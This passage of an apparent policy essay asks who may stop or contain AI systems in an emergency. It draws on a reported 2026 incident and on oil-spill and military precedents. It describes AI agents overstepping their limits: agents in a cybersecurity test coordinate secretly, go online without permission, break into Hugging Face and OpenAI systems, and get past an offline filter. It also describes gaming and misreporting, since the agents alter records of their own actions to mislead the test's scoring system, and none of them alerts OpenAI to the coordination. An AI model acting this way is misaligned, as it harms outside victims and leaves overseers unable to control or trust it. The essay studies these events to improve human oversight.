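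Withdrawing a model can be just as easy technically and still do much more damage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cost lives. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers could come to depend on them. More customers are likely to depend on a model that has been in use for a year. A developer could limit the damage by arranging backups for critical customers in advance, or by keeping the model available only to emergency services. Once outsiders have their own copies of the model, the developer can no longer cut off their access.

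Deletion is easier to judge because it is rarely urgent. A model that is switched off and disconnected does no further damage, so there is little risk in waiting, while a mistaken deletion is permanent. If someone is trying to steal the model, the engineer can usually cut the connection instead of deleting it.

Publishing a warning is riskier than phoning the victim, because a public notice may tell other attackers about a weakness before the victim has fixed it. Executives and lawyers should therefore agree on public warnings, even if they let the engineer make a private call when nobody senior answers.

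Acting against another party's systems is the worst candidate for delegation. Suppose the agents have left a program on the other company's server, and the engineer could remove it by getting in the same way the agents did. The engineer would not know what else depends on that server, might be breaking the law, and would be repeating the intrusion they were trying to end. The owner can remove the program with far less risk once someone tells them where it is.

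### "When in doubt, act" is not enough

Under the Army's rule, subordinates should act when they are unsure whether to ask first. This often makes sense in battle, because a unit that stands still may give the enemy an opportunity. In an AI crisis, stopping and continuing may both be dangerous, and it is not obvious which one counts as acting.

Suppose a model that helps an emergency phone line decide which callers need an ambulance first starts sending patient records to an unknown address. If the engineer withdraws the model, callers may wait longer for help. If the engineer leaves it running, more records will leak. Telling the engineer to act does not resolve the choice between these harms, but a prepared backup might, because the engineer could then withdraw the model without delaying help.

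Cutting an attacker's connection quickly can be a mistake, even if the cut is reversible. O'Brien and colleagues note that cybersecurity teams sometimes avoid showing an attacker that they have noticed, so that they can learn who it is and how to keep them out. An engineer who rushes to cut the connection could alert the attacker before the team has learned this. But a team that keeps watching AI agents attack someone else is letting the victim be harmed in order to gather information.

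A company should therefore name the action it wants in case of doubt. For example, it could tell staff to cut an agent's access if the agent reaches an outside system, unless the security lead has already told the shift to keep watching. By default, staff would wait for an executive before making public statements. These defaults will sometimes be wrong, but staff can practice them, and two engineers are less likely to do opposite things for the same reason.

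### When an insider abuses the authority

The unilateralist's curse describes a problem among people who all mean well, but delegated authority can also be abused. A malicious employee could stop a rival team's run just before a deadline, or delay a run to benefit a competitor they secretly work for. Such a stop might look exactly like an honest false alarm. If ten people have the authority and each independently has a 1 percent chance of abusing it in a given year, the company faces an almost 10 percent chance of at least one abuse that year.

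Outsiders could also misuse the authority by stealing an engineer's account or faking an alarm. For instance, an attacker might make a model that was helping to defend the company's network look dangerous, so that an honest engineer switched it off.

Some emergency powers are much more useful to a thief than others. For example, someone authorized to "move the model somewhere safe" has an excuse to copy it. People with delegated authority should therefore be able to reduce what an AI system can do, but not copy the system or give anyone new access to it. This limit does not prevent all abuse, since switching off the emergency line's model could kill people, but it makes theft harder to disguise as caution.

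The company could also make the authority expire after a few hours and automatically alert several people whenever someone uses it. For costly actions, it could require a second engineer to agree, which would also help prevent honest mistakes. If the second engineer takes five minutes and delay costs 20 an hour, the check costs less than 2. In the original calculation, the check would save 10 if it lowered the local error rate from 40 to 30 percent. If nobody answers within five minutes, the first engineer could still take any step that is easy to undo.

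These checks must not become so slow that they recreate the delay delegation was supposed to remove. Heavy-handed investigations would also do damage, because an honest engineer who expects to be treated as a saboteur may decide not to act at all. Prompt reporting is some evidence of good faith, but a clever saboteur would report promptly too. A pattern of mistakes is more revealing, and an employee whose false alarms keep hitting the same rival team deserves closer attention than one who makes a single expensive mistake.

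## Who can act in an AI emergency now, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

Frontier developers' published safety policies assign the largest decisions to executives and committees and contain little about staff on shift. Most governments with any relevant power can demand information, but few can order a developer to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since specified that its on-call staff may end an experiment, and must pause it if they cannot quickly rule out a real problem. More authority for staff might have shortened the response to the breach by a few hours, but the longer delays came from people who did not see the danger or did not pass on what they had seen.

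### Who may stop what inside a company

OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes two bodies that review the company's safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the most capable models and advises the leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

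Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar arrangements in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the main decisions about training and release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised emergency procedures and drills, including for pausing training and restricting access to a released model, but did not specify which staff could start them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sent response plans to corporate councils for approval.

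Such arrangements suit the release of a new model, which a company can discuss for weeks, but they do not cover what the engineer should do at 02:00. The companies may have on-call rules that give engineers more freedom, but any such rules are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check them.

OpenAI's new rules are the clearest public example of giving staff below the executives authority to act. Automated monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before acting, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

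The 30-minute rule goes further than the U.S. Army's advice to act when unsure whether to ask first, because it also covers doubt about what is happening. An engineer who thinks the activity may be an authorized test has half an hour to confirm it. In the 02:00 case, the engineer would have to pause the run by 02:30, an hour before the executives could meet.

OpenAI has said less about the other decisions. It plans to "clarify decision rights" for isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart, as well as for stopping an activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Neither document contains those rules. The documents tell engineers when to pause an experiment but not whether to contact the victim.

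### Demanding information and ordering a stop

The European Union has the broadest powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model under Articles 91 and 92. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it under Article 93. A provider that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

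This is close to a power to stop a system, but it would probably have been of little use in July. The Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Commission would also have needed to know about the breach, and even OpenAI did not know about it until a week after it ended.

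American states rely on developers to report incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the July breach may not have qualified under that category. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

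A 15-day reporting deadline would not have sped up the response to the July breach, because OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert that started its investigation. Reporting duties matter more when a company knows about an incident and prefers to keep quiet. They also let officials see patterns that no single company can see, but they do not give state officials in California or New York the power to shut down an AI system.

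No US federal law written for AI lets an agency order a developer to halt a training run. A court might issue an injunction, or a president might claim emergency powers, but neither route has an established procedure for acting at short notice. Stix and colleagues describe a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which the Department of Energy would evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control incidents. These evaluations would help the government learn about a danger but would not give it a way to stop one.

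Even information can be hard to get without the legal power to demand it. Fortune (2026) reports that two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI after the breach whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, which individual members of Congress cannot do.

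### What people at OpenAI saw before the breach

Nearly everything the public knows about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July and excludes the company's own investigation and repairs. No independent investigator has published an account of who at OpenAI knew what.

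| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
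| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had compromised an internal software service | They took the service offline that day and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem | It resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | Its security team cut the intruder's network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible | It disclosed the intrusion publicly |
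| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | It told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI was still investigating | It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The team that saw the message board in May did so more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI has not explained why this did not lead to a wider response. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it writes that they "should have".

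On 27 June the responders worked out that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the message board and moving through the network. The responders were on call, had direct evidence and considered whether to stop the test, which is roughly the position mission command is meant to put people in. They advised against stopping it. OpenAI does not say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped the test on their own authority.

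Their advice may have seemed reasonable, since the test was meant to measure how well models could hack, and an attack during such a test is less obviously out of bounds than one by an agent filling in a spreadsheet. But pausing a test usually does little harm, because the company can run it again. A default of pausing when in doubt would have helped more here than wider discretion, because the responders might have used that discretion to reach the same conclusion.

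The outage a week later shows that OpenAI's staff could act quickly once they recognized a security problem. They opened an incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, took the service offline, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they also cleared the message board and fixed the flaw the agents had been exploiting.

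OpenAI fixed the problems it understood. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or see why the agents' communications mattered, although the responders of 27 June had identified the board and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

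The company also could not count on the agents to report one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that investigators looked at roughly 1,200 agents and found that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI to the unauthorized coordination, and none did.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 UTC they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

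If the new rule had been in force and the alert had paged someone at once, that person would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. This is the strongest case for delegated authority in the episode, though it depends on the alert counting as severe. OpenAI has not said what its responders did during those hours. They may have been waiting for permission or still working out which test was responsible.

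All three alerts that reached OpenAI's responders came on a weekend: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. Most of the intrusion at Hugging Face also happened over a weekend, as the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes. The disclosure says Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It is therefore realistic to plan for an emergency that falls to whoever is on shift at an awkward hour.

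Even a well-designed rule may be too slow. On 11 July, stolen credentials appeared on the agents' message board 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and then gives them another 30 to decide. If the upload had been the first sign of trouble, the credentials could have been circulating before OpenAI notified its staff.

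OpenAI replies that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company tested them on an incident it already understood, after improving their ability to detect that kind of behavior. The test is weaker evidence of how they would perform in a new incident.

Stopping the tests was also only the first step. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything involving that family of research models. On 29 July it found another saved version still in use and shut that down too. Even an engineer with full authority to stop a model would need to know everywhere it was running.

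### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The last action of the intrusion came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

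The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The same credentials appeared in both investigations, and Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in its evidence.

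Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so no engineer there could have warned Hugging Face, however much authority they had. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the test. Contact between the two security teams might have helped after 16 July. If they had compared the addresses and credentials in their files on 17 July, OpenAI could have begun to stop its agents two days earlier.

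Hugging Face ran into another obstacle that permission to act would not have removed. Its responders wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. The company now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

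### The Medicare portal and the training pauses

In a separate incident, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The developer discovered this in August, at least a month later, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Delegating decisions could not have shortened the delay before discovery, because nobody had yet noticed the incident.

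The second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on the date of the discovery in August. Lawyers or executives may have held the notice back, or staff may have needed time to establish what had happened. The dates alone don't show which. If the delay came from a rule that only executives may contact a government, a company could shorten it by giving a duty officer conditional authority to send a brief first notice. This would not help if the executives themselves did not want to tell anyone. A legal deadline would be a better remedy for that, but California's would send the report to a state office, not to the government whose portal was affected.

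In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to safety and security work and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said this took substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its research. In a September update, *Path to Astra*, it said the large run had restarted on 28 August.

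OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it offline, and that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If the first account is right, OpenAI went from stopping one run to the wider pause within about five days. In the earlier case, nearly four weeks passed between the on-call advice of 27 June and the end of all work on the research model in July.

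A company-wide pause affects every team and may last for weeks, so an on-call engineer should not be the one to order it. The obstacle is usually that leaders are unwilling to order it themselves. OpenAI's leaders showed they would accept a costly pause after a public embarrassment, but that is weaker evidence of what they would do if only their own staff knew of the danger. Delegation does little to overcome this reluctance, because executives who want a run to continue can restart it the next morning.

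The delays of 2026 therefore had several causes. The entries in the last two columns are inferences from the published dates.

| Delay | Most likely cause | Would more authority for staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The May sighting did not alert the leaders handling the July outage | Communication | No |
| The test continued after 27 June | Responders misjudged the evidence | Only with a default of pausing when in doubt |
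| OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July | Communication | No, and it might have sped up the restart |
| OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face | Detection | No |
| Tests ran for five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July | Authority or uncertainty | Possibly |
| Nobody noticed the Medicare access until August | Detection | No |
| Australia received notice only on 10 September | Authority, will or communication | Possibly |

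### What the response proposals say about authority

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues raised the question of who decides but did not answer it. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, two proposals that RAND published in 2025 focus on readiness, coordination and the institutions a response would need.

Stix and colleagues sort incidents by severity into "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. They worry that a vague definition encourages people to raise false alarms. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a deviation, since the companies contained it and nobody has reported damage on a national scale. But its severity became clear only afterward, so a responder who waited for a higher category before acting would have waited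 too long. In the summary of their playbook, they also call for emergency plans that are easy to enact, but they don't name who should enact them.

Gruetzemacher comes closest to assigning authority, with automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and authorized steps for adversaries. The July breach fits neither category neatly. He lists unplanned coordination among agents as an accident. Yet Forlini reports that these agents altered records of their own actions to mislead the test's scoring system and found new routes after OpenAI closed the old ones, which is how Gruetzemacher expects an adversary to behave. Responders could not have settled on 27 June whether they faced an accident or an adversary. They should not have had to settle it before taking a step as minor as pausing one test, because the same person can take that step in either case.

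His framework also leaves out detecting an incident and verifying that the alarm is real, which took most of the time in 2026. He argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. That may be true of the disasters he has in mind, such as one that calls for shutting down national networks, but it is less true of an intrusion that stays invisible until the victim announces it.

His advice on restarting fits the events of July much better. He warns that responders who relax containment before removing the threat return to the situation they started with. OpenAI did this on 7 July, when it resumed the tests without dealing with the agents' tendency to communicate and break out. A company can safely let many people stop a test, because each needs only one good reason, but restarting it requires someone who has checked that every reason for stopping is gone, including those that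 other teams noticed. At OpenAI, that person would have had to speak to the team from May and the responders from June before approving the restart.

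## Can rival AI companies and governments share an intent without a common commander?

Rivals can share an intent if it is narrow enough for each to carry out with its own people and equipment. AI companies and governments have not yet agreed on one. In 2026 they made several promises about slowing down, accepting outside checks and talking to each other, but the engineer at 02:00 would not have known from any of them whom to call.

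### Unity of effort without unity of command

An army has unity of command, meaning that all its forces answer to one commander, so a dispute between two officers can go to someone who outranks both. Two AI companies have no such common superior, and neither do the United States and China. The most they can achieve is unity of effort, in which organizations that answer to different superiors work toward a common objective.

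US joint doctrine, which covers operations involving several armed services, expects troops to cooperate with civilian agencies and private organizations. An extract in The Lightning Press' *Joint Operations* describes participants coordinating toward common objectives even when they don't belong to the same command.

American emergency services have a more detailed method, called unified command. *Unified Command*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes an arrangement with no single commander. Officials from each responsible organization jointly approve the objectives and write one action plan, but each organization keeps control of its own people and resources. Each employee still reports to only one supervisor, according to FEMA's *Unified Command (Continued)*. If the police want a street cleared of fire engines, the police chief asks the fire chief,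 who gives the order.

The partners also need clear roles, access to information and a shared view of which risks matter most, as FEMA's *Lesson Overview* points out. Liaison officers can carry information between them, but this can go badly when a liaison has little more than a mobile phone, as happened at Fukushima. Finally, the partners need a way to settle disputes, because without an agreed objective they have no plan. For oil spills, US rules let one federal official make the final decision, so "unified command" in that case is closer to unity of command than its name suggests.

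### Deepwater Horizon: the government led, but BP had the equipment

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil flowed for 87 days. Staff of the national commission on the spill described the response in two draft papers, which rely partly on confidential interviews.

*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes a command made up of the Coast Guard, the affected states and BP, which was legally responsible for the spill. A Coast Guard officer had the final say. The rules include the responsible company because it knows its own equipment and will have to pay for the cleanup.

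BP controlled the underwater robots at the wellhead, 5,000 feet down, and the ships above it. One command post was in BP's Houston headquarters. In some parts of the organization, a member of the Coast Guard reported to a BP employee.

The government also knew much less than BP about deepwater wells. According to *Stopping the Spill*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the drilling regulator had at most five people in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the BP meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the regulator's staff what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

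Officials therefore checked whether BP's plans were safe but not whether they were likely to work. In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the top kill would fail if more than 13,000 barrels a day were flowing. The official replied that a government team was about to publish an estimate with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. BP went ahead, and all three attempts failed. The government later estimated that about 60,000 barrels a day had been flowing in early May.

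That night BP's engineers met behind closed doors to work out what had gone wrong. Coast Guard admiral Kevin Cook and the regulator's regional director walked in and said they had a right to be there. This surprised BP's staff, because officials had not insisted on attending before. From then on the government's scientists questioned BP's assumptions and made it plan for the worst case. BP's head of engineering complained that they slowed the work. He had a point in at least one case, when teams from three national laboratories tried to interpret a pressure gauge that was probably clogged.

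The cooperation still achieved a great deal. BP developed several ways of capturing the oil at the same time and spent whatever was needed. One contractor recalled that if a machine shop couldn't take BP's job first, BP bought the shop. Many ships worked close together above the leaking well without a significant accident.

### Where BP, Washington and the states disagreed

BP and the public both wanted the oil stopped, partly because BP faced a penalty for every barrel spilled. But the same penalty gave BP a reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow. At the basic rate of $1,000 a barrel, every million barrels in dispute was worth a billion dollars, and a finding of gross negligence would have tripled that. BP also controlled the access that scientists needed to measure the flow. The commission's staff identified this incentive but did not show that BP acted on it. The low estimates also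 hurt BP, which repeatedly sent too few ships to collect the oil.

The states had their own priorities. All five Gulf governors eventually took over the role of state coordinator from the officials assigned to it. In Louisiana every decision then had to go through the governor's office, which slowed the response. BP gave money directly to states and local governments, and some of them spent it on boom, the floating barriers that hold back oil. This left the joint command with less boom for the places where it would have been most useful.

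Washington also set aside decisions made before the spill. Planners had approved chemical dispersants for use on the surface and named a regional team to decide on other uses, but as dispersants became controversial, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency took over those decisions. Responders wondered why political appointees were replacing work done in advance. The appointees had some justification, since nobody had planned for using dispersants a mile underwater. But anyone who writes a plan for an AI crisis should expect leaders to reopen it once the public is watching.

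### An agreement that held

By July BP had a cap that could close the well completely. But closing it might raise the pressure enough to force oil out through the sides of the well and up through the seabed, where containing it would be nearly impossible. Before closing the cap, BP and the government agreed on what to do at each pressure, measured in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Pressure after closing | Likely meaning | What BP could do |
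|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage to the well | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | Uncertain | Keep it closed for 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Low risk of a leak | Keep it closed for 48 hours |

BP's rivals helped check the plan. About two hours before the test was due to start on 13 July, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. The government delayed the test by a day, and other experts concluded overnight that the risks were manageable. The rivals had been less useful in earlier conference calls, which could include thirty or more people. One participant told the commission's staff that companies worried about their legal exposure and that he rarely saw confidential data.

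BP closed the cap on 15 July. The first pressure readings were just over 6,600 psi and rising slowly. After meeting for an hour and a half, the government's scientific advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Admiral Cook reminded the officials in charge that they had foreseen this result and agreed to allow 24 hours. Overnight a government scientist in California, working from a cell-phone photo of the pressure readings, built a model that explained them without a significant leak, and BP never had to reopen the well.

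The officials were lucky that the advisers were wrong, but they had also limited the risk of waiting. Scientists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape before oil reached the seabed, and the government had set its limit at 20,000. Even if one scientist's first estimate of the leak, 3,500 barrels a day, had been right, waiting 24 hours would have used less than a fifth of that limit. The agreement worked because people with different interests had set the limit before any of them knew the result.

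### How similar is an AI developer to BP?

In an AI emergency, a government would probably depend on the developer's staff in much the same way, because they know the model and control access to the computers and logs. The developer might also have reasons to play down the damage. Even honest experts can be wrong about their own systems. Responders at Macondo spent nearly ten days trying to close one part of the well's safety device through a panel that controlled a different part, because the rig's owner had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

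Time is the biggest difference. The government needed about five weeks to develop effective oversight of BP, which is far longer than many AI incidents would last. Before an emergency, officials would need their own experts who already know the developer's systems. The Coast Guard also had legal authority to direct BP, whereas no federal AI law gives US agencies equivalent power. And from the first day, BP wanted to stop the oil, while a developer might want to keep its model running.

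The commission's staff mentioned a possible remedy they had not fully considered, which was to give an independent person, rather than a company executive, the authority to use the company's resources in an emergency. For AI, this could be an outside specialist who trains with the developer's staff and can tell them to shut a system down. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but a specialist who first saw the system during the emergency would be as lost as the regulators in Houston were.

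### National restrictions in Afghanistan

Military coalitions face the same problem when governments agree on a goal but limit what their troops may do. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had a shared mission to help the Afghan government provide security, but many governments placed restrictions, known as caveats, on their troops. Germany, for example, kept most of its troops in the relatively quiet north and allowed them to help elsewhere only temporarily. The heaviest fighting was in the south and east, so a commander who needed a battalion there could not simply send a German one.

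In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman traced many of these restrictions to domestic politics. Coalition governments, whose parties had to agree first, tended to impose tighter limits than presidents or single-party governments. A clearer statement of intent from the commander would not have removed these limits.

The allies found it easier to agree on emergencies. At their 2006 summit in Riga, they broadly accepted that their troops could help each other in an emergency despite the usual restrictions. AI companies might likewise agree to help each other during an attack, even if they disagree about almost everything else. They should also disclose their restrictions early. If a company's lawyers will never let it share logs, its partners need to know that before they write a plan that depends on those logs.

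### What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

OpenAI made the oldest pledge alone. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and the charter names no outsider to judge whether a rival qualifies. The pledge is about ending a race, so it offers no guidance for an incident already under way.

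More recent proposals are about speed. One is a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", but a letter cannot assign emergency duties to anyone. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow improvements to its most capable models. He committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment, that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

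So only Anthropic and OpenAI promised anything specific in that exchange. Evaluators at the two companies might notice the same danger appearing in both, but they can help only if someone lets them talk to each other. The commitment does not give evaluators the power to stop a model.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Its measures could make each company better prepared, but auditors and board committees usually work over months. The reported terms also do not cover what one company should do when another's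 AI attacks it.

The US-China agreement comes closest to an emergency arrangement. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

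In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. An official in either country who discovered an incident that week would have had no published rule for using the channel.

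The two countries have some common ground. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's AI safety framework makes preventing loss of control a principle, and separate guidance sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity. California's law and the European Union's code of practice also cover loss of control, but officials who recognize the same danger still have to agree on when to contact each other.

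### Why rivals hold back

The most obvious obstacle is the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Countries face the same problem. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship can produce.

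Secrecy makes this worse. A useful warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do, or which of the victim's defenses failed. BP faced a milder version of this problem in July 2010, when it warned staff and officials that the pressure readings could move markets and told them not to share the readings unless strictly necessary. If everyone had read that as a ban, the scientist in California might not have received the photo.

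Competition law is also a concern because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay new models could look like such a limit, even if the motive was safety. Sharing information about an attack is much less risky. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies would still want legal advice before an emergency, since the oil executives' worries about liability in 2010 may have made their advice more cautious.

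Rivals may also fear that others will not reciprocate. How much this matters depends on how much they could lose before they find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 10 if it pauses while its rival secretly carries on. When a company warns a rival about an attack, the sender loses 1 through embarrassment and spares the recipient a loss of 20. If each company sends the other one warning a year, both are 19 better off. If the rival never sends one back, the first company has lost only 1 by the time it decides to stop.

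### What rivals could agree on

Enemies have made narrow agreements of this kind before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They went on competing in nearly everything else, and neither had to trust the other's intentions, because both would have suffered if an accident had been mistaken for an attack.

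Warning victims is the easiest aim for AI companies to share, and the Hugging Face breach showed the need for it. Each developer could keep a duty desk that other developers' engineers can call at any hour. The caller would report the affected addresses and when the traffic began, without describing the model. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and companies could adopt the same principle among themselves.

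Containing a system that spreads is harder, but companies can still divide the work by ownership. The developer shuts down its agents, the victim isolates its machines, and a cloud company suspends any accounts the agents are using. Nobody has to obey a rival, so most disputes don't need a judge. Each party should save its logs, because a victim that wipes a server may destroy evidence another victim needs.

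This division would fail if an owner refused to act. Suppose a model had copied itself to a data center whose operator did not believe the warning. The developer would have no right to break in, and only a government with authority over the operator could force it to act. If the data center was in China and the developer in California, the two governments would need to talk within hours.

To warn each other about AI incidents, the governments would need to agree on a threshold, and specialists quoted by VOA differ on where it might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would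 produce earlier warnings but also more false alarms. The governments could use both, with technical staff exchanging routine warnings and political leaders joining only for the gravest cases. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on warnings it has received.

Some participants would abuse any such system. A company might send a false warning to make a rival shut down a product before an important launch, or a government might use the reports to learn about the other side's models. Recipients should therefore respond to a warning by checking their own systems, and decide for themselves whether to shut anything down. With a record of who sent each warning and whether it proved correct, they would soon learn whose warnings deserved an immediate response.

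## Who answers when someone acts on pre-agreed intent?

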